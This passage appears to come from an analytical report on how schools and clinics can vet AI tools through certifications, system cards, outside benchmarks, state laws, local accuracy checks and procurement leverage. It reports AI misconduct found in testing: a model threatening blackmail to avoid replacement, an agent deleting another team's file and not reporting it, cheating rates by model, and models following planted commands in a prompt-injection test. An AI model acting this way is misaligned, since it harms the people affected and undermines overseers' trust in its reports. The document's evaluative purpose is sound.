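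OpenAI holds the certificate for both its consumer and business products, including the free ChatGPT account a teacher might open. The certificate therefore covers more than the company's SOC 2 report.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Testers send the vendor's product difficult or hostile messages and record how often it fails, and the vendor must repeat the tests every few months to keep the certificate. That would address layers 2 and 3 in the product the school uses, with the application vendor's instructions and filters in place.

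The company also arranges insurance for certified agents, which gives it a reason to care whether the tests work. If certified products keep causing claims, somebody loses money, as in cyber insurance. But it will take years of claims to learn which tests predict harm. Meanwhile, the vendor pays for the certificate, as it does for SOC 2, and a buyer can't learn the failure rates from the certificate alone, so a school should ask for the test results.

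The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, STAR for AI, falls between the two. Its controls are more specific to AI than those of ISO 42001, but even at Level 2, assessors mostly check whether the company has them. An AI tutor could respond badly to messages about self-harm while its vendor met every control, if the vendor had a documented process for handling the failures.

### What system cards and outside tests add

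System cards report how the model itself behaved in tests, which the vetting documents in a trust center do not. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a fictional scenario in which an engineer who was having an affair planned to replace the model. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. OpenAI's card for its o3 model, published a month earlier, reported that the model made up answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, twice the rate of the previous model.

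Both models are now old, and developers publish new cards for new models. The cards are public, free and often unflattering, but they are hard for a school to use. They are long (the card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages), and each developer picks its own tests, so a district can't meaningfully compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's.

An outside tester can solve the second problem by giving every model the same test. Gray Swan, a security startup, began doing this publicly in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, which cover topics such as help with chemical weapons and whether an agent cheats on its tasks. The cheating test has 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another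 team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table don't mean much. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could be about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for a margin of error of that size to explain. The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

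The table also shows that buyers can't use a company's ISO 42001 certificate to choose among its models. OpenAI and Google both hold the certificate, but their models are at opposite ends of the table, and two of Google's own models are 55 percentage points apart.

For a school, the cheating score matters more with an agent that files attendance reports or cleans up pupil records than with an algebra tutor that only chats. The agent might mark a job as done without doing it, while the tutor has fewer chances to cheat. Other benchmarks on the tracker seem more relevant to the tutor, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test and 30.7% on one for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics. Agreeing with a child's wrong answer makes a tutor worse, and SREB's questions specifically cover manipulating a child into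 staying longer.

The models rank differently on different tests. In a test of hidden instructions, an attacker plants commands in material that the model reads, such as an email to the school office. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, with a 2.3% chance of following a planted command at least once over 15 different attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download and run, had a 94.3% chance. So an association could not recommend one model to all its members as the safest.

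Outside tests can also give different results for the same companies. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, with a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Yet those two developers have the seven best scores in Gray Swan's cheating test. The results don't contradict each other, because the British tests used an older OpenAI model and harder, more adversarial tasks. They do show that a cheating rate depends on the test as much as on the model.

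Gray Swan has a commercial interest, since it sells private evaluations to the developers it scores, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. This arrangement is better than the one for SOC 2 because a developer can't choose which tests Gray Swan runs or decline to have its score published. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to pass them, a tactic that worked well in the example of the 200 fixed messages.

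Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that the tracker should encourage a "race to the top" among AI companies. That would be a form of market discipline, and it depends on buyers choosing models partly by these scores. The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

### Would a questionnaire have found the difference?

The forms that schools and clinics commonly use probably wouldn't reveal how often a vendor's model cheats. None of SREB's 29 questions would elicit this. On a yes/no form like the AI-CAIQ, a company whose model cheats in 0.8% of runs and one whose model cheats in 62.8% can both truthfully tick yes to a question about testing. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has a field for performance, but vendors often give no results there.

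CHCANYS's question about known limitations and "unexpected behaviors" comes closest to covering cheating. A candid vendor might mention it in its answer, but an application vendor may not know about the problem, and it has no reason to raise one its customer hasn't heard of.

The district would do better to ask a much shorter question: which model does the product use, by name and version? The vendor knows the answer, can't easily be vague about it, and would plainly be lying if it gave a false one. The district, or anyone advising it, can then look the model up on the tracker and find the system card.

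The answer can quickly go out of date, though. An application vendor may switch models to save money, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line, and one of them is at the bottom of the table above. If districts can't see which model answers their pupils, a vendor that pays for a better one is in the same position as Akerlof's owner of a good car. So the question should also cover whether the vendor will tell the district before it changes the model.

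### How much developers disclose

A district that learns the model's name will find that some developers publish much more than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop overstates how much any one developer's disclosure declined. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14.

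The index found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The last two matter most to a school. For example, a developer could count how many conversations with children under 13 its filters flag, but a school has nowhere to look up that figure.

IBM's score of 95 measures how much it publishes, not how well its models behave. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and its score may be high because those customers ask for documentation. That would be a hopeful sign for vetting, but one company is weak evidence, and the large developers in the middle of the index also sell to businesses.

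### What state laws make developers publish

Legislators are starting to require disclosure about layer 4. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the most powerful models and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment and how far outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

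| Law | In force | Serious incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report to the state within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report to the state within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

These laws cover the item that scored zero on every checklist in the comparison, and they apply even if no school asks. A developer that sells through the tutoring company has to publish its framework even if the district doesn't know the framework exists.

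But they leave out most of what a school cares about. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one child to self-harm falls far below that threshold. The main duties also don't apply to the tutoring company, which is far too small and doesn't train a frontier model. Incident reports go to the state, not to customers. California's emergency services office is due to publish only an anonymised annual summary, so a clinic couldn't use it to find out whose model had the incident.

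A buyer without expertise can still check that the developer has published a framework, that a report exists for the exact model in the product, and that the report came out no later than the model did. These checks involve names and dates and would take a few minutes. They would have caught Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the law applied at the time. But two people in a school IT office can't be expected to judge whether the risk assessment is any good. Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details, so even an expert will sometimes have to guess.

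The Illinois audits could help with that, because they would give the buyer a second opinion. Their value will depend on who picks the auditor, who pays, whether anyone repeats a sample of the auditor's tests, and how much of the result is public, all of which the SOC 2 market handled badly. If the developer chooses the firm and only a one-page statement is published, a clinic in 2028 will learn little from the audit.

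## Whether a non-expert can judge the answers

Even a full audit report helps a clinic only if somebody there can tell a good result from a bad one, which is premise 3. Doing so takes three separate skills:

- **Asking** means knowing which question bears on the danger.
- **Interpreting** means knowing whether the answer is good enough. If a vendor reports a sensitivity of 80%, someone has to know that the tool misses one case in five, and whether that is acceptable.
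- **Checking** means finding out whether the answer holds for the buyer's own patients or pupils.

A clinic can copy its questions from CHCANYS in an afternoon. Learning to interpret the vendor's answers is much harder, and checking them requires the clinic's own records. Hospitals are useful for studying all three tasks (asking, interpreting and checking) because many of them employ statisticians and eventually learn what happened to each patient. A school district with two IT staff is unlikely to do better.

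### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures are about predictive AI, which gives each patient a score, such as the chance of returning to hospital within a month. These scores are easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because hospitals can compare them with what happened to the patients.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey that about half of US hospitals answered. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their health-record software. Of those, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy on local data and 74% had checked for bias. Fewer had checked all or most of them:

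| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% |

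Belonging to a health system mattered more than size. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds were only nine percentage points behind the largest ones in reporting that they had tested models for accuracy, while independent hospitals were 35 points behind system members. The most likely reason is that a system can pay for one team of analysts and share it among its hospitals. But the survey asked about data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because head office had tested the model on patients in the city. That test wouldn't show that the model works in the rural hospital.

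The gap also seems to be growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals in health systems that checked accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals that did so fell from 44% to 41%. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used these tools, so the three-point fall may be due to chance.

A University of Minnesota team, using the same survey's 2023 answers, found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues report 80% for accuracy that year, but they include hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. Without those hospitals, Chang and colleagues' figures are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to the Minnesota team's.

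According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the Minnesota team also found that hospitals that checked their models locally had more often built their own tools. This finding is more worrying for small buyers, because the people who can test a model are the ones who can build one, and an institutional buyer has no such staff. Most hospitals are buyers, and MedTech Dive reports that 79% of those with predictive models got some from their records vendor.

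All these figures probably make hospitals' checking look better than it is. The person who answered was usually the chief information officer, and 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, while 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. Nobody asked what a check consisted of, or whether a bad result led the hospital to switch anything off. The figures also leave out generative tools such as note-takers. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative tools in their records software in 2024. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector has asked the federal health department for support in evaluating AI tools.

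### What one hospital found when it checked

The best-known local check was of a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, the largest American seller of hospital records software, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

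In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off within the range Epic recommended, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. But changing the cut-off couldn't have improved the AUC, which already takes every possible cut-off into account. A lower cut-off would have caught more patients but also produced more false alarms. Part of the gap probably came from definitions. The original model treated antibiotic orders as a clue, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

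Epic did change the product. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. This looks like an example of Schwartz and Wilde's informed minority, since one expert customer tested the model and every customer could get the new version. But the pressure came through a medical journal and the press, and there is no sign that lost sales contributed much. The new advice also gives hospitals more work, which Michigan can do more easily than a 20-bed hospital with no analyst.

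Any hospital could have requested the AUC, and a hospital with a statistician could have interpreted it. Epic's figure may even have been accurate for the data Epic used. Only a check against local patients showed that the figure didn't hold in Michigan.

A small hospital could have done a rough version of that check without a statistician. Nurses could have tallied the next 100 alerts and noted how many of those patients turned out to have sepsis. At Michigan's rate, about 12 would have. To see what the model missed, someone in the records office could have pulled the files of the last 30 sepsis patients and looked for an alert in each. About 20 would have had none. Both jobs are clerical. The only expertise needed is knowing to look for sepsis patients who got no alert, and someone with training could have written that instruction once for every hospital.

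### The federal disclosure rule

For a short time, the US government asked vendors questions on hospitals' behalf. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, finalised a rule on predictive tools in certified products. From January 2025, vendors had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who built the tool, who paid for it, the data it learned from and how well it performed. Healthcare Dive reported that vendors would also have to explain how to use the tool, its known risks and how they maintain it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records software.

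The California Attorney General's office (2026) compared the resulting document, usually called a model card, to a nutrition label, which is a little generous. A food label gives the amount of sodium and the percentage of a day's allowance, so a shopper who knows nothing about sodium can still use it. A model card can give an AUC of 0.76 with nothing to compare it to.

The model card requirement is about to end. In December 2025 the government proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counts only 14 criteria cut in the version released on 26 October 2026. The final rule still removed the model card requirements, along with a duty on vendors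 to manage the risks of these tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so vendors formally owe hospitals the 31 facts until then.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-care blog, describes how ONC and its critics disagree about whether anyone used the cards. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belongs with the Food and Drug Administration and under the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

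Both can be right. If a committee of six opens the card once, before buying a tool that then scores 20,000 patients a year, a log of bedside openings would show almost no use, even if the card had decided the purchase. But the commenters needed to show that committees did read the cards, and nobody seems to have published a count. The national survey can't settle the question because its latest published round dates from 2024, before the duty began. ONC has therefore removed the cards on evidence about bedside users rather than committees, and the case for keeping them rests mostly on what committees should have been doing.

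From 28 December a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them itself. It could use the model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies. On the card, the vendor describes the tool's intended use, training data and known risks, then reports results for usefulness, fairness and safety. The card also has a space for explaining how to interpret each result, which is the help a non-expert most needs, but the vendor writes the explanation. In 2020 Epic could have reported its AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on such a card and called this good performance, and a hospital would have had no reason to doubt it.

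### How much a clean sample proves

Buyers who do run a check tend to conclude too much from it. Suppose a clinic tries an AI note-taker, a doctor compares 100 of its notes with recordings of the consultations, and none contains a serious mistake. The clinic may conclude that serious mistakes almost never happen.

As with the ten tricks in Purdue's example, the chance that n notes in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate of mistakes. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 100 clean notes, the true rate could still be 3%, so a doctor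 who writes 20 notes a day could be signing a seriously wrong one about every other day.

| Clean notes in a row | True rate could still be as high as | Reading time at ten minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | under 2 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that the clinic picked the notes at random and that the doctor spots every mistake. A doctor who catches half of them can rule out only error rates above about 6%. If the vendor picked the notes, the calculation doesn't apply.

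A small sample is much better at exposing a bad product than at confirming a good one. If 5% of notes contain a serious mistake, the chance that 100 notes are all clean is about 0.6%, so a clinic that spends 17 hours reading 100 notes will almost certainly notice the problem. It will probably notice a 1% failure rate (the chance is 63%), but it will usually miss a rate of one in a thousand.

### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

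Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Its advertising claimed a rate of less than 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations, or invented statements, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same rate.

By the rule of three, someone would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 25 years. A company of this kind might still manage it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. Software could screen them for a person to review, but the measured rate would then depend on how many hallucinations the software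 misses; if it misses half, the true rate is double the reported one.

No hospital could have confirmed Pieces's claim with a pilot. If 100 summaries contained no severe hallucinations, the hospital could conclude only that the rate was below about 3%, which is 3,000 times the advertised rate of 1 in 100,000. But a single severe hallucination in those 100 would have been strong evidence against the claim, because at the advertised rate the chance of seeing one was about 1 in 1,000.

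The Texas Attorney General's office (2024), in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, announced an agreement with the healthcare AI company Pieces on 18 September 2024. It alleged that Pieces had put its products into several Texas hospitals after making false and misleading statements about the products' accuracy and safety. The office concluded that the advertised metrics were likely inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them.

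Pieces denies wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also pointed out that the industry has no agreed way of classifying hallucinations by severity. The state didn't publish an error rate of its own, so outsiders don't know the true figure.

The point about severity explains much of the trouble, and it doesn't help Pieces's case. If each company decides what counts as severe, a summary that invents an allergy could be severe at one company and moderate at another. A rate of 1 in 100,000 then depends as much on the definition as on the software. The hospitals that bought the product were large, with doctors and probably statisticians on staff, yet there is no public sign that any of them disputed the number before the state did.

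A clinic with neither could still have asked how many summaries a person read to get that figure, and for an example of a mistake the company counted as moderate. If a person had read 2,000 summaries and found no severe mistakes, the clinic could have divided 3 by 2,000 to get a rough upper limit of 0.15%, which is 150 times the advertised rate. The example would have let any nurse judge whether she would also call the mistake moderate.

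### Questions that a non-expert can use

Purdue's questionnaire pairs weak answers with strong ones, which helps show which questions work for a reader with no AI training. An office worker could confirm some of the strong answers in a few minutes, but others would mislead anyone who doesn't know statistics.

| Subject | Weak answer | Strong answer | What a non-expert can do with the strong answer |
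|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff oversee the AI | The "Send" button stays off until someone edits the draft and ticks "Reviewed"; supervisors audit 10% of emails a month | Try to send an unedited draft; ask for last month's audit |
| Updates | The system updates itself | The old version stays until the new model passes an in-house test | Ask to see the last test result |
| Wrong outputs | Users can ignore them | Staff can flag a reply, and the system pauses if errors pass 5% in a week | Flag a reply and see what happens; compare the weekly figures with 5% |
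| Performance | Users are happy with it | It summarised 50 meetings, and staff rated its accuracy 4.5 out of 5 | Ask for the lowest ratings |
| Bias | Training has removed it | An audit of 100 interactions found no significant difference between standard and nonstandard English | Very little without a statistician |

The last two rows can mislead. An average of 4.5 out of 5 across 50 summaries could come from 25 fives and 25 fours, or from 43 fives, three twos and four ones, in which case seven summaries were bad. Asking to see the lowest-rated summaries would show which is true.

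The weakness of the bias audit is harder for a non-expert to spot. Suppose the tool answered 45 of 50 queries in standard English correctly, and 38 of the 50 that were not in standard English. Its error rates would be 10% and 24%, yet the difference would not be statistically significant on the usual tests because the samples are so small. A report of "no significant difference" would be true but would sound like good news. City officials, too, have had trouble interpreting the metrics that vendors report. Purdue's committee can at least discuss such an answer, while an administrator working alone would probably mark it as a pass.

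The top three rows don't depend on interpretation because they give the reader a pass mark (5% in a week), a document to inspect (the last audit) or a test to run (pressing "Send"). An organisation can rewrite most ordinary vetting questions in one of these forms. "Do you monitor accuracy?" becomes "Send us last month's figures, and tell us the figure at which you would switch the tool off." "Will you notify us of changes?" becomes "Send us the last two notices you sent to customers."

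Schools and clinics also have more expertise in testing than they may realise. Nobody in the district can read a system card, but the school counsellor knows what a good reply to a suicidal fourteen-year-old looks like. In a morning, the counsellor could write 30 messages of the kind that distressed pupils send, type them into an ordinary pupil account, and read the replies. That is better evidence than the vendor's ten messages from last spring. Teachers can test replies to wrong algebra in the same way, and a nurse can compare a draft note with the visit she has just attended. They can judge these outputs using the skills of their own jobs, without understanding the model.

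The counsellor's test uses a small sample, so thirty good replies show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. A rate near 10% would be far too high for messages about suicide. The district can therefore use the test to reject a tutor but not to certify one. The counsellor should keep the 30 messages and send them again whenever the model changes.

Once a tool is in use, staff can test it at almost no extra cost by recording their corrections. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, has been trying out AI that screens requests for treatment in six states, with clinicians reviewing what it doesn't approve. Nonalgorithmic, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests the AI had held back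 (22 of every 38). This doesn't prove that the AI was faulty, since a cautious screening tool is supposed to pass doubtful cases to people. But anyone can understand the number, and a clinic could keep a similar tally by noting how often its doctors rewrite an AI draft.

Pass marks are the weak point, because somebody has to choose them. Purdue doesn't justify its 5%, which may be fine for drafting emails but would be alarming for drug doses. A clinic without an expert can sometimes use its own current performance as the pass mark. If its doctors' handwritten notes contain a serious mistake 2% of the time, it can check whether the AI's notes do better on the same visits. But few clinics know their own error rate, and to measure it well they would have to read several hundred notes. Data security and severe risks have no everyday performance to compare with, so a specialist outside the clinic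 has to set those pass marks.

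## Whether a refusal to buy costs the vendor anything

When a school counsellor tests the algebra tutor and gets bad replies, the vendor has no reason to change it unless someone at the district refuses the product or holds out for a fix (premise 4). The lost sale must also cost the vendor more than the fix would (premise 5).

The best account of what buyers do at this point is a study of city governments. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and five of the seven cities couldn't build AI tools themselves. The researchers asked each employee to describe how an AI purchase would go, then compared the answers with the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates.

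The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, the sample leans towards large cities, and they didn't interview any vendors. Cities were only starting to write rules for AI at the time, so some probably have stricter ones now. But a clinic or a small school district has fewer staff than most of these cities, so its bargaining position is probably weaker.

### Purchases that skip vetting

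A formal city purchase starts with a published request for proposals. Vendors reply in writing, and a committee scores them. In one city, ten employees gave each proposal up to 15 points on several criteria, then invited the top three vendors to give demonstrations. Lawyers then negotiate a contract. Most guidance on buying AI assumes this process, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities in other ways:

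| Route | What happens | What the city usually skips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing card | An employee buys a cheap subscription with a city card | Competing bids, contract negotiation and, in some cities, any IT review |
| Free account | An employee signs up online | The same, and the city may not know the account exists |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university gives the city a tool | Competing bids and sometimes the contract |
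| Piggyback contract | The city joins a contract that another government negotiated | Competing bids and often the chance to add terms about AI |

"Most" is the researchers' judgment from the interviews, since they didn't count purchases.

Cities let employees make small purchases on their own because they use price as a rough measure of risk. This makes sense for school buses, but an AI tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor, which might have used it to improve its models. An IT director in that city, whom the researchers call Adrian, said his department knew little about purchases below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. The algebra tutor, at $20,000 a year, might fall below such a limit.

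Other cities had closed this gap. One sent every vendor deal, including donations, through a central review, and another ran its AI reviews through an online purchasing system that staff already had to use. Schools may be ahead of some cities here, at least on paper, since 86% of the districts in CoSN's survey had some approval process for free tools.

### What happened when vendors wouldn't answer

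Even when employees asked questions, many vendors refused to give basic information, often because they considered it their intellectual property. They wouldn't say whether the training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train models on the city's data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Answers about copyright and accuracy might reveal something to a competitor, but it's hard to see what a competitor could learn from whether a vendor would train on the city's data.

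This problem predates chatbots. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent public-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their own AI systems, such as what data the systems were trained on.

Some vendors were much better. One that sold autonomous drones told the city where the drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places. The drones stayed the same, but residents were probably safer because the vendor was candid.

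What happened after a refusal depended mostly on who had the authority to stop a purchase. An IT director called Rebecca asked a vendor how well its model performed, and the vendor replied that this was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase, and its policy listed that reply as unacceptable, so she turned the product down. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI could only advise. Johnson and colleagues report that many purchases there went ahead even though the vendor did not meet the city's standards.

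To do this, Rebecca needed a rule against buying from vendors that don't answer and the authority to apply it, but no expertise in AI. A district with two IT staff could write the same rule in an afternoon, although it would have to persuade the superintendent to follow it. A vendor could still satisfy the rule by sending a meaningless figure.

Nobody knows what Rebecca's vendor did next. It may have started publishing its results or moved on to a city that didn't ask for them. The interviews are good evidence that buyers can refuse, but they can't show whether vendors improve as a result.

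### Why buyers stay

Refusing is easiest before the contract starts, but that is also when buyers know least. Cities often had to sign before they could use a product, and after the product had caused harm, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Another city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Switching vendors is expensive once a product is in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district already uses one AI tutor and learns that a rival's is safer. The district values the improvement at $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over a three-year contract. Switching would take 600 hours of office and IT work, plus four hours of training for each of 100 teachers. At $40 an hour, those 1,000 hours would cost $40,000, so the district stays. If it had been choosing its first tutor, either product would have required this work,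 and the $30,000 would have decided the choice. The vendor can therefore ignore a complaint from an existing customer that might have lost it the original sale.

One of the seven cities stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Video calls are easy to move to another service, but office software and records systems are much harder to replace. Six of the 19 employees described trouble turning off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities depended on. Because the cities already used that software, there was no separate purchase to refuse. Three employees also described AI vendors that wouldn't let the city keep its data out of AI training.

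The buyer may also have no better alternative. A school district can choose among many tutoring companies, but most of them build on models from a few developers. If the fault is in the model, the district could change vendors and still get the same fault.

A small buyer also has little chance of getting a better contract. If changing one clause takes ten hours of a vendor's lawyer's time at $400 an hour, it costs $4,000, a fifth of what the district pays in a year, and the vendor may reasonably prefer to lose the sale. An employee who pays by card or opens a free account usually can't negotiate and accepts the vendor's standard terms. Bargaining through a cooperative spreads the lawyer's fee over many buyers.

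### What business customers changed at OpenAI

If small buyers can't influence a vendor, larger or better-informed customers might do it for them, as the informed minority argument predicts. The best-known possible example is a change OpenAI made on 1 March 2023. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reports that, after criticism from developers and users, the company said it would stop training models on data customers sent through its API (the connection other companies' software uses to reach its models) unless they opted in. OpenAI also limited storage of that data to 30 days.

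OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had changed its plans because customers "clearly want us not to train on their data", according to Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs*.

That is probably true, but it isn't the whole explanation:

- **The timing suggests a sales motive.** OpenAI opened the ChatGPT model to API customers on the same day, and it needed businesses to trust it with their data.
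- **Customers weren't the only pressure.** Candid.Technology, relaying TechCrunch's interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that legal challenges to generative AI also played a part.
- **The change was smaller than the headlines.** Gizmodo (2023) reported that customers could already opt out before March, so OpenAI changed the default and not what was possible. In the extract on Slashdot's *OpenAI Will No Longer Use Customer Data To Train Its Models*, Brockman says that some of the announced changes weren't really changes.
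- **It was probably cheap.** OpenAI could still train on conversations from the millions of people who used ChatGPT directly.

Customers seem to have won a modest improvement in layer 1, partly because every buyer could understand it. Customers can't easily check that OpenAI keeps its promise, but breaking it would expose the company to lawsuits.

OpenAI currently doesn't train by default on data from its API, ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Enterprise. A tutoring company that spends $50 a month on the API therefore gets the same default protection as a bank, and that protection covers the pupils' messages it sends. This is what the informed minority argument predicts.

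The protection that business customers won does not cover individual accounts. In 2023 OpenAI continued to train on the conversations of people who used ChatGPT directly unless they turned this off, and individual users still have to change a setting or use Temporary Chat to prevent it. So if a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into a personal account without doing either, OpenAI may train on it. OpenAI can offer the two groups different terms because it knows which kind of account each customer has.

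Zero retention, under which the developer doesn't keep a customer's messages after answering them, spread even less. In March 2023 Altman offered API customers less than 30 days' storage only "on a case-by-case basis". Some accounts now have what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. This is an individually negotiated term, which Schwartz and Wilde excluded from their argument, and it doesn't help customers who don't ask for it. A district could ask its tutoring company whether it has the option. Zero retention also makes misuse harder to detect, since developers look for signs of it in stored messages.

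### Buyers who want fewer limits

Altman's announcement, which Gizmodo reproduced, promised customers better privacy but also said that OpenAI had dropped a safeguard. It had removed its "pre-launch review", a check on customers' applications before they went live, and had made its usage policies "more developer-friendly". A tutoring company could now put a chatbot in front of children without OpenAI looking at it first. Altman didn't say that customers had asked for this, but it is easy to see why they would welcome it.

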